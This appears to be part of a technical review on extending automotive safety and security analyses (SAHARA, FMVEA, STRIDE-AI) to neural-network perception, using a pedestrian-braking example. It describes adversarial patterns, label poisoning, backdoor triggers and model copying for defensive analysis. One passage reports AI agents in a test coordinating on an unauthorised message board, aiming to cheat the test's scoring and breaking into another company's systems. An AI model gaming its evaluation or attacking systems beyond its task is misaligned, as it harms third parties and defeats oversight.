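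| Multi-stage attacks | Analysts score each threat separately, and no step links them | Analysts consider one cause at a time, and the developers suggest adding attack trees | Misuse sequence diagrams show the attacker's steps in order |

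## Which assumptions fail when the component is a trained model?

Training examples replace much of the written specification for a learned component, so some of the assumptions behind SAHARA, FMVEA and CHASSIS fail. An emergency braking system illustrates which ones fail and which still hold at least in part.

### The braking example

A camera behind a car's windscreen films the road ahead. A neural network draws a box around every pedestrian it detects in each frame. If a box lies in the car's path and the driver doesn't react, the braking controller, which is ordinary software, stops the car.

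The carmaker bought street images from a supplier, whose staff had drawn a box around each person, and trained the network to reproduce those boxes. Nobody at the carmaker wrote rules for recognising a pedestrian. Training sets the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output. From time to time the carmaker retrains the network with more images and sends the new weights to its cars over a mobile connection.

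In each of the following events, the network misses a pedestrian and the car doesn't brake:

- **Event A:** someone crosses an unlit road at dusk, and the network doesn't detect them. There is no attacker.
- **Event B:** someone crosses in daylight, wearing a coat with a printed pattern that an attacker designed to fool the network. The wearer may not know this.
- **Event C:** an attacker at the supplier deletes the boxes around some of the pedestrians in the training images. The carmaker trains the network on these images, and the new weights miss people whom the old ones detected.

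### Listing the failure modes

FMVEA requires a list of the ways each component can fail, and for a network's output that list is short. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, argue that mistakes in training can only raise the error rate. The result is always a wrong output for some input, as with most software failures, so they conclude that the standard's existing advice on failure analysis still applies.

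Campean, Yildirim and colleagues (2024), in *Extending the function failure modes taxonomy for intelligent systems*, also found that a short list works. They started with the seven failure modes in the car industry's FMEA handbook: no, partial, degraded, intermittent, unintended, exceeding and delayed function. They added "early function" and tried the list on a cruise control that reads traffic signs. Degraded and exceeding function don't apply when the output is a category such as "pedestrian", which is either right or wrong. For the braking network, an intermittent failure would be a box that flickers from frame to frame, and an unintended one would be a box where nobody is standing. A missed pedestrian would come under partial function, which includes wrong values.

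Analysts can therefore still list failure modes, but events A, B and C all end up in the same row. The hard part is listing the scenes that could cause a miss. In *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2024), Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues at the supplier Bosch point out that light, weather, colours and textures can combine in a practically infinite number of ways. Instead of listing scenes, they list 14 general reasons why a neural network used for driving may fail, such as poor labels or too few examples of rare situations, up from nine in their previous version.

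Microsoft's catalogues have changed too. *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019), a joint work by Microsoft and Harvard, lists 11 intentional failures, which an attacker causes, and six unintentional ones. Event B is an "adversarial example in the physical domain" and event C is a "poisoning attack". Event A could fit three of the unintentional entries: the network encountered conditions that differed from its training, it couldn't handle a common disturbance such as low contrast, or nobody tested it in realistic conditions. The entries overlap because most of them describe causes in the FMEA sense. This makes the catalogue useful for filling in the cause column, although Kumar and colleagues warned that it might be incomplete.

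A successor covers AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence, often by using other software. According to Microsoft's *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems*, the company's AI Red Team, which attacks Microsoft's own systems to find weaknesses, based the taxonomy on a failure mode and effects analysis. Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025) explains that the taxonomy separates safety failures from security failures, and new failure modes from those already known in other AI systems. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) added seven categories, including one for images that look harmless to people but contain hidden instructions for an agent. By then, tests had confirmed some of the team's predictions, refuted others and revealed failure modes it hadn't anticipated.

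These agents have little in common with a braking system, but their history suggests that a carmaker shouldn't treat its list of causes as complete.

### Failures without a fault

In an ordinary FMEA, a failure has a cause such as a short circuit or a programming error. Event A has no such cause. The camera works, the computer calculates correctly, and the weights are exactly those the carmaker released. ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, so a separate standard, ISO 21448, covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), including hazards that arise when a system works as built but not well enough.

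Abrecht and colleagues use the standard's chain of cause and effect, which fits event A as follows:

1. The triggering condition is the poor light.
2. The functional insufficiency is the network's inability to recognise people in such light.
3. The output insufficiency is the missing box.
4. The hazardous behaviour is that the car doesn't brake.

Salay and colleagues count problems in the training set as faults. If the carmaker had ordered 10,000 images taken at dusk and the supplier had delivered 1,000, that would be a fault in the usual sense, because the data would differ from its specification. But the component can still fail when the supplier delivers the whole order, because no set of images covers every scene. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (National Academies, 2025) explains that the training examples serve as the component's specification, which is always incomplete.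 An image taken in the dark may also contain too little information.

Salay and colleagues doubt that anyone could write a complete specification for recognising a pedestrian. They recommend partial ones, such as a rule that a pedestrian must be less than nine feet tall. This rule would help the braking system ignore a lamp post but wouldn't help it detect a pedestrian it had missed.

The absence of a fault also affects how analysts estimate frequency. They can often estimate a hardware part's failure rate from experience with similar parts, but a network's error rate depends heavily on the scenes it encounters. Suppose a network misses 1% of pedestrians in good light and 10% in poor light, and 5% of encounters happen in poor light. The average miss rate is 1.45% (0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 10%), which is close to the good-light rate even though the network misses pedestrians ten times as often in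 poor light. Abrecht and colleagues warn against relying on such averages, which also give a distant pedestrian as much weight as one right in front of the car.

Duplicating the component doesn't protect against the model's errors either. A second computer protects against a short circuit in the first, but if both run the same weights on the same image, both will miss the same pedestrian. Salay and colleagues therefore suggest using pedestrian detectors with different models and training sets, so that disagreement between them can reveal a possible error.

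A component can also cause this kind of hazard even if a HARA rates it as uncritical. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026), written by engineers at the chipmaker Qualcomm, analyses a function that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on suitable roads. If the perception software wrongly classifies a road as suitable, drivers may let go when they still need to steer. The HARA rated unintended activation as QM because the driver remains responsible for the car. A separate SOTIF analysis rated the hazard S2 for severity and C2 for controllability, which under ISO 21448 calls for a closer look at the remaining risk.

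Abbaspour and colleagues then assume, for discussion, that this risk is too high, and add a requirement for different kinds of sensors to confirm that the road is suitable. Their example shows that a team could fail to ask whether the risk is too high if it stopped at the QM rating. It doesn't prove that the function is dangerous, because the high risk is assumed.

### Vulnerabilities without a repair

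Engineers can repair many of the vulnerabilities in an FMVEA, for instance by making the test stand's control panel check each device's identity. The weakness behind event B, which Abrecht and colleagues call brittleness, is harder to remove. A change to the image that makes no difference to a person can greatly change the network's output.

*On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (2021) compares the 2019 Microsoft entries with two public catalogues, CVE and CWE, and argues that CWE is the better match. CVE lists individual flaws in particular products, which manufacturers can usually fix with an update, while CWE lists general types of weakness. A carmaker that learns of one coat that fools its model can add pictures of it to the training data, but a coat with another pattern may still fool the model.

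One defence is adversarial training, in which engineers train the network on altered images with the correct labels. Abrecht and colleagues note that this can reduce accuracy on normal images or make the network more sensitive to some natural disturbances. A measure against event B could therefore make event A more likely.

The National Academies report that even the best results on RobustBench, a benchmark that tests networks under attack, are not much above 70% accuracy. These results show that years of work haven't solved the general problem, though they don't measure how often a printed coat would fool a car. Mathematical proofs that a network withstands attack cover only restricted changes, such as small alterations to the pixels, and the proof methods don't scale to large networks.

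Updating the weights also differs from correcting a line of code. Salay and colleagues explain that training can produce a different network even from the same data, and that changing the data may produce a very different internal structure, so it is hard to reuse parts of an earlier safety assessment. After retraining the network to recognise the coat, the carmaker would have to check again that the network detects everyone else.

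Event B may not break any security rule. The attacker needs no password or forged message, because anyone may wear a coat on a public road. Kumar and colleagues conclude that seven of their 11 intentional failures, including physical adversarial examples and poisoning, don't violate the usual rules on access. Yet they classify event B's kind of attack as a loss of integrity, and they define integrity as an assurance that only authorised parties can modify the system. That definition doesn't quite fit event B, because nobody has modified the system.

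The usual assumption still holds for the software around the network. If the car installs new weights without checking who sent them, engineers can add that check. The other four intentional failures are closer to this familiar kind of problem, and include tampering with a model while someone downloads it and exploiting a bug in software the network depends on.

### Telling an accident from an attack

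All three methods allow an accident and an attack to have the same effect, but analysts expect to be able to find out afterwards which one occurred, so that they can correct the estimate for that cause. If a steering lock engages while the car is being driven, investigators can look for a burnt circuit or a forged message in the log.

After event A or B, they would find an image of a pedestrian with no bounding box. In event B, the coat might make them suspicious, but they would still have to establish that somebody had designed the pattern to fool the network, because an ordinary fashion print could have the same effect by chance. Abrecht and colleagues name changing fashion as one reason the world can come to differ from the training data.

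Event C is just as hard to recognise. A box an attacker deleted looks the same as one an annotator forgot to draw, and the National Academies list missing boxes among the ordinary errors that reduce performance. The carmaker might notice if all the deleted boxes belonged to wheelchair users. But a network can also perform poorly on wheelchair users without any attack, because few appear in the training images.

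The cause still matters when engineers choose a remedy. For event A, the car could slow down or turn up its headlights when the network is uncertain, but this would do little about the coat in event B. A radar sensor could help with both, because it depends on neither the light nor the pattern. Abrecht and colleagues recommend starting from the underlying weaknesses, since the same wrong output can have different triggers that need different countermeasures. In an FMVEA, it makes sense to give events A and B separate rows, even though accident reports may never show how often each occurs.

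Microsoft's 2019 catalogue sorts failures by intent, which may be unknown after a crash. The 2025 version sorts them by consequence, classing loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability as security and harm to users or society as safety. Event B could fall into both categories under the 2025 version.

Schmittner and colleagues designed FMVEA's attack scores for human attackers, but AI agents can also carry out attacks. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that OpenAI had given the agents hacking tasks and disabled the usual safeguards to measure their abilities. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the agents coordinated the attack over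 several days on a message board that nobody had authorised. Shivam reports in *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate* that about 700 agents took part and that their original aim was to cheat the test's scoring system. The attack doesn't fit FMVEA's failure column, because the agents shared out the work and pursued an aim, which a random failure doesn't involve. It doesn't fit the attacker column either, because nobody at OpenAI had told the agents to attack Hugging Face, so there is no human attacker whose motivation and capabilities an analyst could score.

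### Training data as part of the component

The three methods focus mainly on the system as it will operate. FMVEA analysts, for example, derive their list of components from the functions the system performs. The supplier's image collection performs no function in a moving car, so it wouldn't appear on that list. In event C, the attack is over before the new weights reach the car. The weights come from the carmaker, and every security check in the car confirms this.

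*White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) states that accidental or intentional faults can enter a learned component during data collection, model design, training or implementation. Kumar and colleagues cite an experiment with a model that calculated doses of the blood thinner warfarin. Adding malicious samples at a rate of 8% changed the dose by about 75% for half of the patients.

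Such an attacker may not need special access. Kumar and colleagues give the example of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations, so ordinary users could corrupt it by talking to it. In event C, the need for special access depends on who deletes the boxes. An outsider would have to break into the supplier's systems, but an annotator already has permission to edit the boxes.

Testing should reveal that the new weights miss more pedestrians, unless the attacker also deleted boxes from the test images, which is possible if they come from the same supplier. The test would then count a missed pedestrian as a correct result. The National Academies recommend that a separate team collect its own test data, which would reduce this risk.

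Even independent tests can miss a backdoor, a flaw that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. In one experiment that Kumar and colleagues describe, a network mistook stop signs for speed limit signs only when they had a special sticker, which ordinary test images wouldn't have contained.

Someone could also tamper with an ordinary control unit before it is in use, for example at the factory, but engineers can compare that unit with its specification. The closest thing the braking network has to a detailed specification is its training data, which the attacker has changed. Salay and colleagues observe that a trained model is correct by construction with respect to its training set, within the limits of the model and the learning algorithm. In that sense, a network that does not respond to the pedestrians in event C has learned what its data specified.

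Each over-the-air update also changes the analysed component, and the new weights can bring new errors even if the camera, the computer and the braking controller stay the same. Changes in the streets can cause errors without any update. Abrecht and colleagues mention electric scooters, which were missing from many datasets, so a network would generally classify their riders as pedestrians. For emergency braking, this mistake may be harmless if the car stops in time, but a rider moves much faster than a pedestrian, and a controller that expects walking speed could brake too late.

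## How can a SAHARA-style analysis cover a neural network?

A search of a large preprint server found no published case of SAHARA being applied to a learned component, although journals or conference proceedings may contain one. The closest match, *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026), presents a workflow for neural networks in self-driving cars that carries out both a HARA and a TARA on the same network. The paper doesn't mention SAHARA or STRIDE, but it addresses the same problem, and its gaps help show what SAHARA would need for the braking network.

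### Five weaknesses, two analyses

Pavlitska and colleagues start from five known limitations of neural networks, rather than from what the vehicle does, as an ordinary HARA would. For each limitation, they ask how it could cause an accident and how an attacker could exploit it.

| Limitation | Meaning | Hazard | Example of a threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | The network does badly on scenes unlike its training data | The car hits an object that the network failed to detect in unfamiliar conditions | Someone puts an unfamiliar object in front of the car |
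| Efficiency | The network needs a lot of computing power | The car brakes or steers too late | Someone uses flickering lights to slow the network down |
| Explainability | Developers can't follow how the network reaches its output | Failure modes stay hidden because nobody can check the model properly | Someone causes errors that nobody can trace |
| Plausibility | The network is confident about things that can't be real, such as a floating pedestrian | The car swerves or brakes for a false obstacle | Someone places an object with an unrealistic shape in the scene |
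| Robustness | Small changes to the input cause errors | The car crashes because of an input that someone designed to fool it | Someone puts a sticker on a vehicle, and the network sees an empty road |

The workflow has six steps:

1. The team defines the system. Here it is the perception module, which receives camera images and passes a list of objects, or a labelled map of the image, to the software that plans the car's path.
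2. For the HARA, the team asks how each limitation could disturb the module's function. For the TARA, it lists the assets and the security property that each one needs, such as integrity.
3. The team writes down the hazards and the threat scenarios. Each scenario covers the attacker, the means of attack, the vulnerability and the expected outcome.
4. It rates each hazard for severity, exposure and controllability, and each threat for impact and feasibility.
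5. It turns these ratings into an ASIL for each hazard and a risk level for each threat.
6. It derives safety goals from the hazards and decides whether to reduce or accept the risk of each threat.

The HARA and the TARA share the system definition from the first step and the list of limitations. In the worked example, the team then rates hazards and threats separately, and no threat changes a hazard's rating. At the end, the team can compare the safety goals with the security goals.

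The comparison is most useful where the two analyses differ. Pavlitska and colleagues consider lack of plausibility a fairly small safety problem but a larger security problem, because an attacker can choose objects that mislead the car without triggering its usual safety responses. A team that did only a HARA would probably address this limitation last.

### What the risk levels rest on

Pavlitska and colleagues rate five threats as high risk, three as medium and one as low. All five high-risk threats concern generalisation or robustness. The low-risk threat is an attacker delaying the network's output on its way to the planning software. The researchers would accept this risk and monitor it.

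Two of the high-risk threats resemble events B and C. The sticker that makes a vehicle look like an empty road has a high impact but only medium feasibility, because the attacker must get physically close. Uploading manipulated images to the training data has high feasibility, and the stated reason is "easy injection". That rating is reasonable for a dataset anyone can contribute to, but it seems too high for event C if the attacker is an outsider who must first break into the supplier's systems.

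The feasibility ratings also aren't all based on the same kind of reason. In ISO/SAE 21434, as Abouelnaga and Jakobs describe it, feasibility is high if an attack takes little effort and very low if it takes a great deal. One reason for the ratings, the need to get close to the car, does concern effort. But Pavlitska and colleagues rate an unfamiliar object as medium because such inputs are rare, and rarity doesn't hinder an attacker who brings the object along. They rate an implausible object as low because the car could detect it if someone monitored the output, which depends on the car's defences rather than the attacker's effort.

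In the risk table, one of the nine entries, "Data shift leads to detection failure", doesn't mention an attacker. A team that copied this wording could rate the feasibility of event A as if an attacker had caused it, even though dusk occurs naturally.

The authors acknowledge that the risk levels are their own judgement, without incident data or a panel of experts to check them. Their finding that generalisation and robustness matter most is plausible, but the nine ratings can't confirm it.

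### How the workflow differs from SAHARA

| | SAHARA | Pavlitska and colleagues' workflow |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | The vehicle's functions | Five limitations of neural networks |
| Search for threats | STRIDE | Assets and their security properties |
| Rating of a threat | SecL, from resources, know-how and criticality | Risk level, from impact and feasibility |
| Link between the analyses | Threats with criticality above 2 go to the safety team | Shared definition of the system, and a comparison of goals at the end |
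| Errors without a fault or an attacker | No prompt | Lack of generalisation is on the list |
| Decision about each threat | None | Reduce the risk or accept it |

The workflow's main advantage for a learned component is its list of limitations, which leads the team to event A, an event that SAHARA's steps might miss. But SAHARA has the clearer hand-over from security to safety analysis, since a team following Pavlitska and colleagues could finish both tables without asking whether a threat violates a safety goal.

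### One hazard for all three events

SAHARA's first step for the braking system is an ordinary HARA. One hazard is that the car doesn't brake for a pedestrian. Analysts can find it by asking about omission, meaning that the system doesn't provide a function when it should. *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems' Perception Capabilities* (Molloy and McDermid, 2022) lists omission among its simple prompts for analyzing a whole vehicle.

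As an illustration, the hazard might receive these ratings:

- S3 for severity, because the pedestrian may die.
- E3 for exposure, because people often cross in front of cars in towns but seldom on other roads.
- C2 for controllability, because the driver still has to watch the road and may brake in time.

The sum is 8, which gives ASIL B. Controllability is the most debatable rating. A rating of C1, which would lower the result to ASIL A, is hard to defend because the system intervenes only when the driver hasn't reacted. The argument for C1 is that any driver can press the brake pedal.

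The rating would be higher in a self-driving car. *SaSeVAL* (2021), an approach to testing safety and security together, includes a HARA of a car that fails to warn of road works and doesn't return control to the driver. This hazard also has S3 and E3, but it has C3 because the driver doesn't have to monitor the road in automated mode, so the result is ASIL C. Pavlitska and colleagues also choose C3 for the robustness hazard, because the most automated cars have no driver to fall back on. A carmaker that moves its pedestrian detector from a braking assistant to a self-driving car therefore can't keep the old ASIL.

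The team rates the hazard once, whatever the cause. The pedestrian is just as badly hurt whether the network missed them because of poor light, a printed coat or missing labels. But this works only if the team describes the hazard broadly. Otherwise, it could divide a serious hazard into many situations that each look minor. For example, if it rated "no braking on an unlit road at dusk" separately, exposure might fall to E2 and the hazard to ASIL A. With E1, the hazard would be rated QM.

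The wording of the safety goal also matters. According to *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018), a safety goal usually aims to prevent the malfunction behind a hazard, reduce the harm or make the situation easier to control. Event A has no malfunction to prevent. A goal that describes what the car does, such as "the car must brake for any pedestrian in its path if the driver doesn't react", avoids this problem, and all three events violate that goal.

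The HARA also requires a safe state, which could be to switch off automatic braking and warn the driver. The car would not reach this state in any of the three events. Molloy and McDermid note that the decision-making software has to treat the perception system's model of the world as true, because it has nothing else to check the model against. The braking controller therefore receives a model showing an empty road and carries on as normal. To use the safe state, the car needs a second source, such as a radar, to check the network's output against.

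### Finding the attacks with STRIDE

In the second step, the team looks for threats. Event C is easy to classify because deleting boxes from the training images is tampering with a data store. It may also involve spoofing, if an outsider logs in with an annotator's password, or repudiation, if the supplier keeps no record of who edited which image and an annotator can later deny deleting the boxes. But analysts check only what is in their diagram, so if they draw only the car, they will never apply STRIDE to the supplier's images.

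Event B is harder to classify, and none of the likely categories fits well:

- Tampering: the camera records the coat accurately, and the image reaches the network unchanged. The attacker has altered the scene in the street, not any data inside the vehicle.
- Spoofing: the person in the coat passes for part of the background, but the camera doesn't check anyone's identity, so there is no authentication to get around.
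- Denial of service: the wearer loses the protection of automatic braking, but the system still works for everybody else.

Tampering is probably the best choice. Pavlitska and colleagues similarly treat a crafted object in the scene as an attack on the integrity of the sensor data. A SAHARA team can reach this classification by drawing the view of the street as a data flow into the camera. Analysts check every data flow for tampering, so they would then have to ask how someone could manipulate what the camera sees.

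They should also note that the attacker changes the scene, because the usual remedies for tampering don't help in that case. A digital signature on the image would only confirm that the car's own camera took the picture of the coat.

Analysts can't find event A using STRIDE, because every STRIDE category requires an attacker. They might still come across it while discussing the hazard, but none of SAHARA's five steps prompts them to look for it.

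### Scoring the two attacks

In the third step, the team scores events B and C for resources (R), know-how (K) and criticality (T). Both attacks can kill someone, so T is above 2 and both go to the safety team. R and K depend on who attacks and what is publicly available.

The scores in the following table are illustrative and don't come from a published analysis. "Low", "medium" and "high" stand in for SAHARA's numbered levels. The last column gives only the direction the SecL would tend to move, though a small change in R or K might not change it.

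| Situation | Resources (R) | Know-how (K) | SecL |
|---|---|---|---|
| B: the model is secret and no attack tools exist | Medium: a computer for designing patterns, and a car of the same type for testing them | High: how to design a pattern that works from several angles on a network the attacker can't inspect | Starting point for B |
| B: someone publishes software that designs such patterns | Medium: the attacker still needs the car | Medium: how to use the software and judge the tests | Higher |
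| B: the model is openly available as well | Low: the attacker can test patterns on a computer | Medium: as above | Higher again |
| B: someone publishes a finished pattern that works | Low: a print shop | Low: none beyond ordering a coat | Highest |
| C: an outsider attacks the supplier | Medium: a computer and tools for breaking into a network | High: how to get in, and which boxes to delete | Starting point for C |
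| C: an annotator attacks from within | Low: the computer they work on | Medium: how to get past the supplier's quality checks | Higher than for the outsider |

The coat, the camera and the network are the same in all four rows for event B, but changes in the outside world have turned the attack from a research project into a simple task. An open model may help the attacker even more than R and K show, because SAHARA doesn't score time. With a copy of the model, an attacker can try thousands of patterns overnight without printing any of them. Abouelnaga and Jakobs explain that the time an attack takes, one of the factors in ISO/SAE 21434, includes the time needed to find the vulnerability.

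For event C, an open model makes less difference, because the attacker deletes the boxes before the new weights exist. Open training data would matter more, since the outsider would no longer have to break in if anyone could contribute images and labels.

The two rows for event C need separate scores because the attackers face different obstacles. *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* (2025) proposes rating a series of attack steps by its hardest step. The outsider's hardest step is probably getting into the supplier's systems. The annotator already has access, and the hardest step is deleting enough boxes to affect the network without a colleague noticing.

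The same work helps show how much publication could matter in a TARA. Under ISO/SAE 21434, a threat with serious impact has a risk level of 3 if feasibility is low and 5, the maximum, if it is high. If event B started with low feasibility and someone later published a finished pattern, its risk level would rise from 3 to 5.

In SAHARA, the ASIL would stay at B throughout while the SecL rose. Neither rating would show that event C can affect far more people, because the altered weights endanger many pedestrians wherever the carmaker's cars drive, while a patterned coat endangers only its wearer. Both attacks have a T above 2, so the hand-over treats them alike.

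### Changes that SAHARA would need

The three events suggest several changes to SAHARA. A team would have to try these proposals on a real system to find out whether they work.

The diagram for the second step should include the training data, the weights and the scene in front of the camera. STRIDE-AI, an adaptation of the checklist for machine learning, could supply further prompts, but even the original categories lead to useful questions once these elements are in the diagram:

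| Element | Prompt | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Scene in front of the camera | Tampering: can someone arrange the scene so that the network misreads it? | Event B |
| Training images and labels | Tampering: who can change them, and would anyone notice? | Event C |
| Test images | Tampering: could the same person change these too? | An attack like event C that testing doesn't detect |
| Weights | Tampering: can someone replace them before they reach the car? | A network that the carmaker didn't train |
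| Weights | Information disclosure: can someone copy them from a car? | A secret model that becomes available to attackers |

Pavlitska and colleagues list the training and update process as an asset but leave it out of the rest of the analysis, because the five limitations don't affect it directly. They assign poisoned training data to the network's behaviour instead. A SAHARA analysis would do better to keep the process in the diagram, because the people who can protect the labels work on it.

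The hand-over can also miss the copying of the weights. The theft injures nobody by itself, so an analyst might give it a low T, and the safety team wouldn't hear of it. But the theft makes event B easier, so the analyst should link the two threats and give the theft the criticality of the attack it enables.

The team should review the scores after the car goes on sale. A practical way to do this is to write the assumptions next to each score, such as "the model is secret" or "no software for designing patterns is available", and rescore the threat if one of them stops being true. The team should also rescore whenever the carmaker sends out new weights. Molloy and McDermid warn that an over-the-air update can change a vehicle's behaviour overnight. A pattern that fooled the old weights may not fool the new ones, so a SecL can fall as well as rise. For event C, every round of training gives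 the attacker a new opportunity.

SAHARA also needs a rule for errors not caused by an attacker. Event A shouldn't receive a SecL or scores for resources or know-how, because there is no attacker whose effort the team could estimate. It should stay attached to the hazard and go to a SOTIF analysis under ISO 21448 whatever the ASIL, because, as Abbaspour and colleagues argue, even a QM rating doesn't rule out such hazards.

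*Triggering Conditions Analysis and Use Case for Validation of ADAS/ADS Functions* (2023) shows how such an analysis could work. Its analysts first build scenarios by adding a single triggering condition to the car's normal operating conditions, which makes the cause easier to identify. They then use a HARA to identify the hazards in those scenarios, but leave out the ASILs. For event A, the team would start with a pedestrian crossing in good light and change only the lighting. The team would later have to test combinations of conditions, because a network that works at dusk and in rain may still fail when it rains at dusk.

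The SOTIF analysis should also cover unnecessary braking. Molloy and McDermid note that a car that brakes for nothing may be hit from behind. Making the network report a pedestrian at the slightest sign of one would help at dusk, but it could also make the car brake unnecessarily more often. The team therefore has to check any remedy for event A against this hazard.

Investigators may not be able to tell after a crash whether event A, B or C occurred, so the analyses of all three should be compared. Molloy and McDermid call it a "hazardous internal system state" when the system's model of its surroundings or of itself differs significantly from reality. A SAHARA team could add such a state under each hazard, for instance "the controller has no record of a pedestrian who is in the car's path", and list poor light, the coat and the deleted boxes as possible causes. *Towards Identifying and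 closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) takes a similar approach to an autonomous test vehicle, where analysts include malicious acts among the possible causes in an ordinary HAZOP. If a crash remains unexplained, the team can review the SOTIF analysis and the SecLs of both attacks together.

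## How can an FMVEA table cover data, training and models?

An FMVEA table has columns for failures and attacks, so it can in principle record all three braking events. But it needs extra rows for the training images, the labels and the weights.

STRIDE-AI, the closest published method, can supply rows for data, training and models. Lara Mauri and Ernesto Damiani presented it at a conference in 2021 and described it more fully in *Modeling Threats to AI-ML Systems Using STRIDE* (Mauri and Damiani, 2022). They apply FMEA to everything developers create or use while building and running a learned component, then map the failure modes to STRIDE.

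### How STRIDE-AI works

Mauri and Damiani call these things assets and sort them into six groups: data, models, actors, processes, tools and artefacts. An artefact can be a model's architecture or its hardware design. Their tables cover data, models and artefacts, and the FMEA has four steps:

1. The people responsible for each asset list its functions.
2. The team notes which functions depend on functions of other assets, which produces a network of functions.
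3. The team identifies defects that can impair a function. These are the failure modes, and each needs at least one cause or effect.
4. Security analysts map the failure modes to threats.

In the second step, the analyst would record that training the braking network depends on the labels and that the braking controller depends on the network's boxes. An FMVEA of the car alone would include only the link to the controller.

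Mauri and Damiani also supply questions for the team. Many are ordinary FMEA questions, such as what has gone wrong with an asset in the past. But one is how someone could abuse or misuse the asset, so the team discusses attackers before the security analysts begin.

The following table gives a selection of their results:

| Asset | How it can fail | Threats | A known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled data | Enough items are missing, false or wrongly labelled | Spoofing, tampering | Changing some labels to plant a backdoor |
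| Validation data, which helps developers decide when to stop training | A single altered item raises the measured error and ends training too early | Tampering, denial of service | Altering a small fraction of the data to shorten training |
| Held-out test cases, which developers use to check a model already in use | Accuracy on these cases doesn't reflect what the application needs | Tampering, information disclosure, denial of service | Adding selected groups of data that make the accuracy misleading |
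| Model parameters, such as weights | The model performs its task poorly | Information disclosure, denial of service, elevation of privilege | Querying the model to build a near-copy |
| Trained model | Real inputs differ too much from the training data | Tampering, denial of service | Replacing the model file with a poisoned one |

Event C fits the row for labelled data, and event A fits the row for the trained model. The trained-model row assigns tampering and denial of service to a failure that can happen without an attacker.

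This happens because Mauri and Damiani first ask which security property a failure mode violates, then look up the matching STRIDE threat. They redefine the properties for machine learning. For example, a model has availability if its outputs are useful and clearly different from random noise. A network that can't recognise people at dusk has arguably lost availability, so the matching threat is denial of service. They treat unclear requirements likewise, although they note that nobody has reported a direct attack on requirements.

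The mapping can help security analysts notice an accidental weakness that an attacker might use, but it loses the distinction between failures that require an attacker and those that don't. FMVEA keeps that distinction, which matters for the braking system because a failure caused by dusk needs a different remedy from one caused by sabotage.

Two other definitions don't quite suit events B and C:

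- **Authorisation** means that only authorised parties can give the model inputs and receive its outputs. A street camera can't meet this condition, because everyone who walks past gives the network an input. The person in the patterned coat breaks the rule, but so does every other pedestrian.
- **Integrity** means that unauthorised third parties can't change or add to the information. This covers an outsider who breaks into the supplier's systems, but an annotator has permission to edit boxes. A carmaker should therefore ask whether the supplier approved each change, and not only whether the person had access.

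STRIDE-AI covers privacy, which FMVEA's severity ratings leave out. Suppose developers train a model F on a training set f, then replace one entry e with a random entry r and train a second model, F′, on f − {e} + {r}. The training set is confidential if someone who observes F learns no more about e than they would from F′. For the braking network, e might be a photo of a particular person crossing a street. If an observer can tell from the network's behaviour that the photo was in the training set, the training set is no longer confidential, even if the car brakes correctly.

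### A trial on solar power stations

Mauri and Damiani tried STRIDE-AI on a system that predicts hardware failures at solar power stations. Sensors send readings to a data logger, which signs them. The energy company removes identifying details, labels the training data and sends the data to an outside platform, where a model learns to predict failures. Staff use the predictions to plan maintenance.

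They analysed two assets in detail: the training data on its way to the platform, and the trained model. For each threat they drew a threat tree, whose branches are the ways of carrying out the threat. The tree for tampering with the training data has one branch for adding false readings and another for changing the labels of real ones. The loggers' signatures let the analyst delete the first branch but not the second, because the company adds the labels after the loggers have signed the readings.

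The same gap exists in event C. The carmaker could have its cameras sign every street image, but the supplier's staff draw the boxes later, so an attacker could still delete the boxes. The supplier would also have to protect the labels, for instance by having annotators sign their edits.

For the trained model, Mauri and Damiani describe an attacker who makes it run on an ordinary processor instead of a graphics processor. This doubles the time each prediction takes, so the results are out of date when they arrive. A short delay may do little harm in maintenance planning, but a car at 50 km/h travels 1.4 metres during a delay of a tenth of a second.

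They scored the threats with DREAD, the Microsoft scheme that also influenced FMVEA. Each factor receives a score from 1 to 10, and the rating is the average:

| Threat | Damage | Reproducibility | Exploitability | Affected users | Discoverability | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing, training data | 5 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 7 | 4.0 |
| Tampering, training data | 7 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 5 | 4.4 |
| Tampering, trained model | 6 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 5.2 |

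All three count as medium risks. Mauri and Damiani acknowledge that DREAD depends on subjective judgement and can give inconsistent results, and they use it only for a quick preliminary assessment.

An average is also a poor way to rate attacks that can kill. Tampering with the training data has the highest damage score in the table but not the highest rating. Even if its damage score rose from 7 to the maximum of 10, its average would be 5.0, below the 5.2 for tampering with the model. FMVEA gives harm more weight because it multiplies severity by the probability score.

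Mauri and Damiani suggest a partial solution, in which a team can give each failure mode its own severity score and use that as the minimum for any threat linked to it. Threats linked to a deadly failure would then stay near the top of the list. Mauri and Damiani don't apply this rule in the solar power example.

Their tables of assets and failure modes also have no column for physical harm. They ask whether a failure could harm end users, but they leave out the consequences when they illustrate the failure modes. The question is too narrow for emergency braking, because the pedestrian isn't a user of the car.

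### The ML FMEA and other safety tables

Other researchers have applied FMEA to learned components, starting from safety. In 2017, Salay and colleagues separated faults specific to machine learning from ordinary faults that only appear specific to it. The machine-learning faults are in the network's structure, the learning algorithm or the training set. But if a neuron in a working network randomly changes its connections, the fault is in the software that runs the network.

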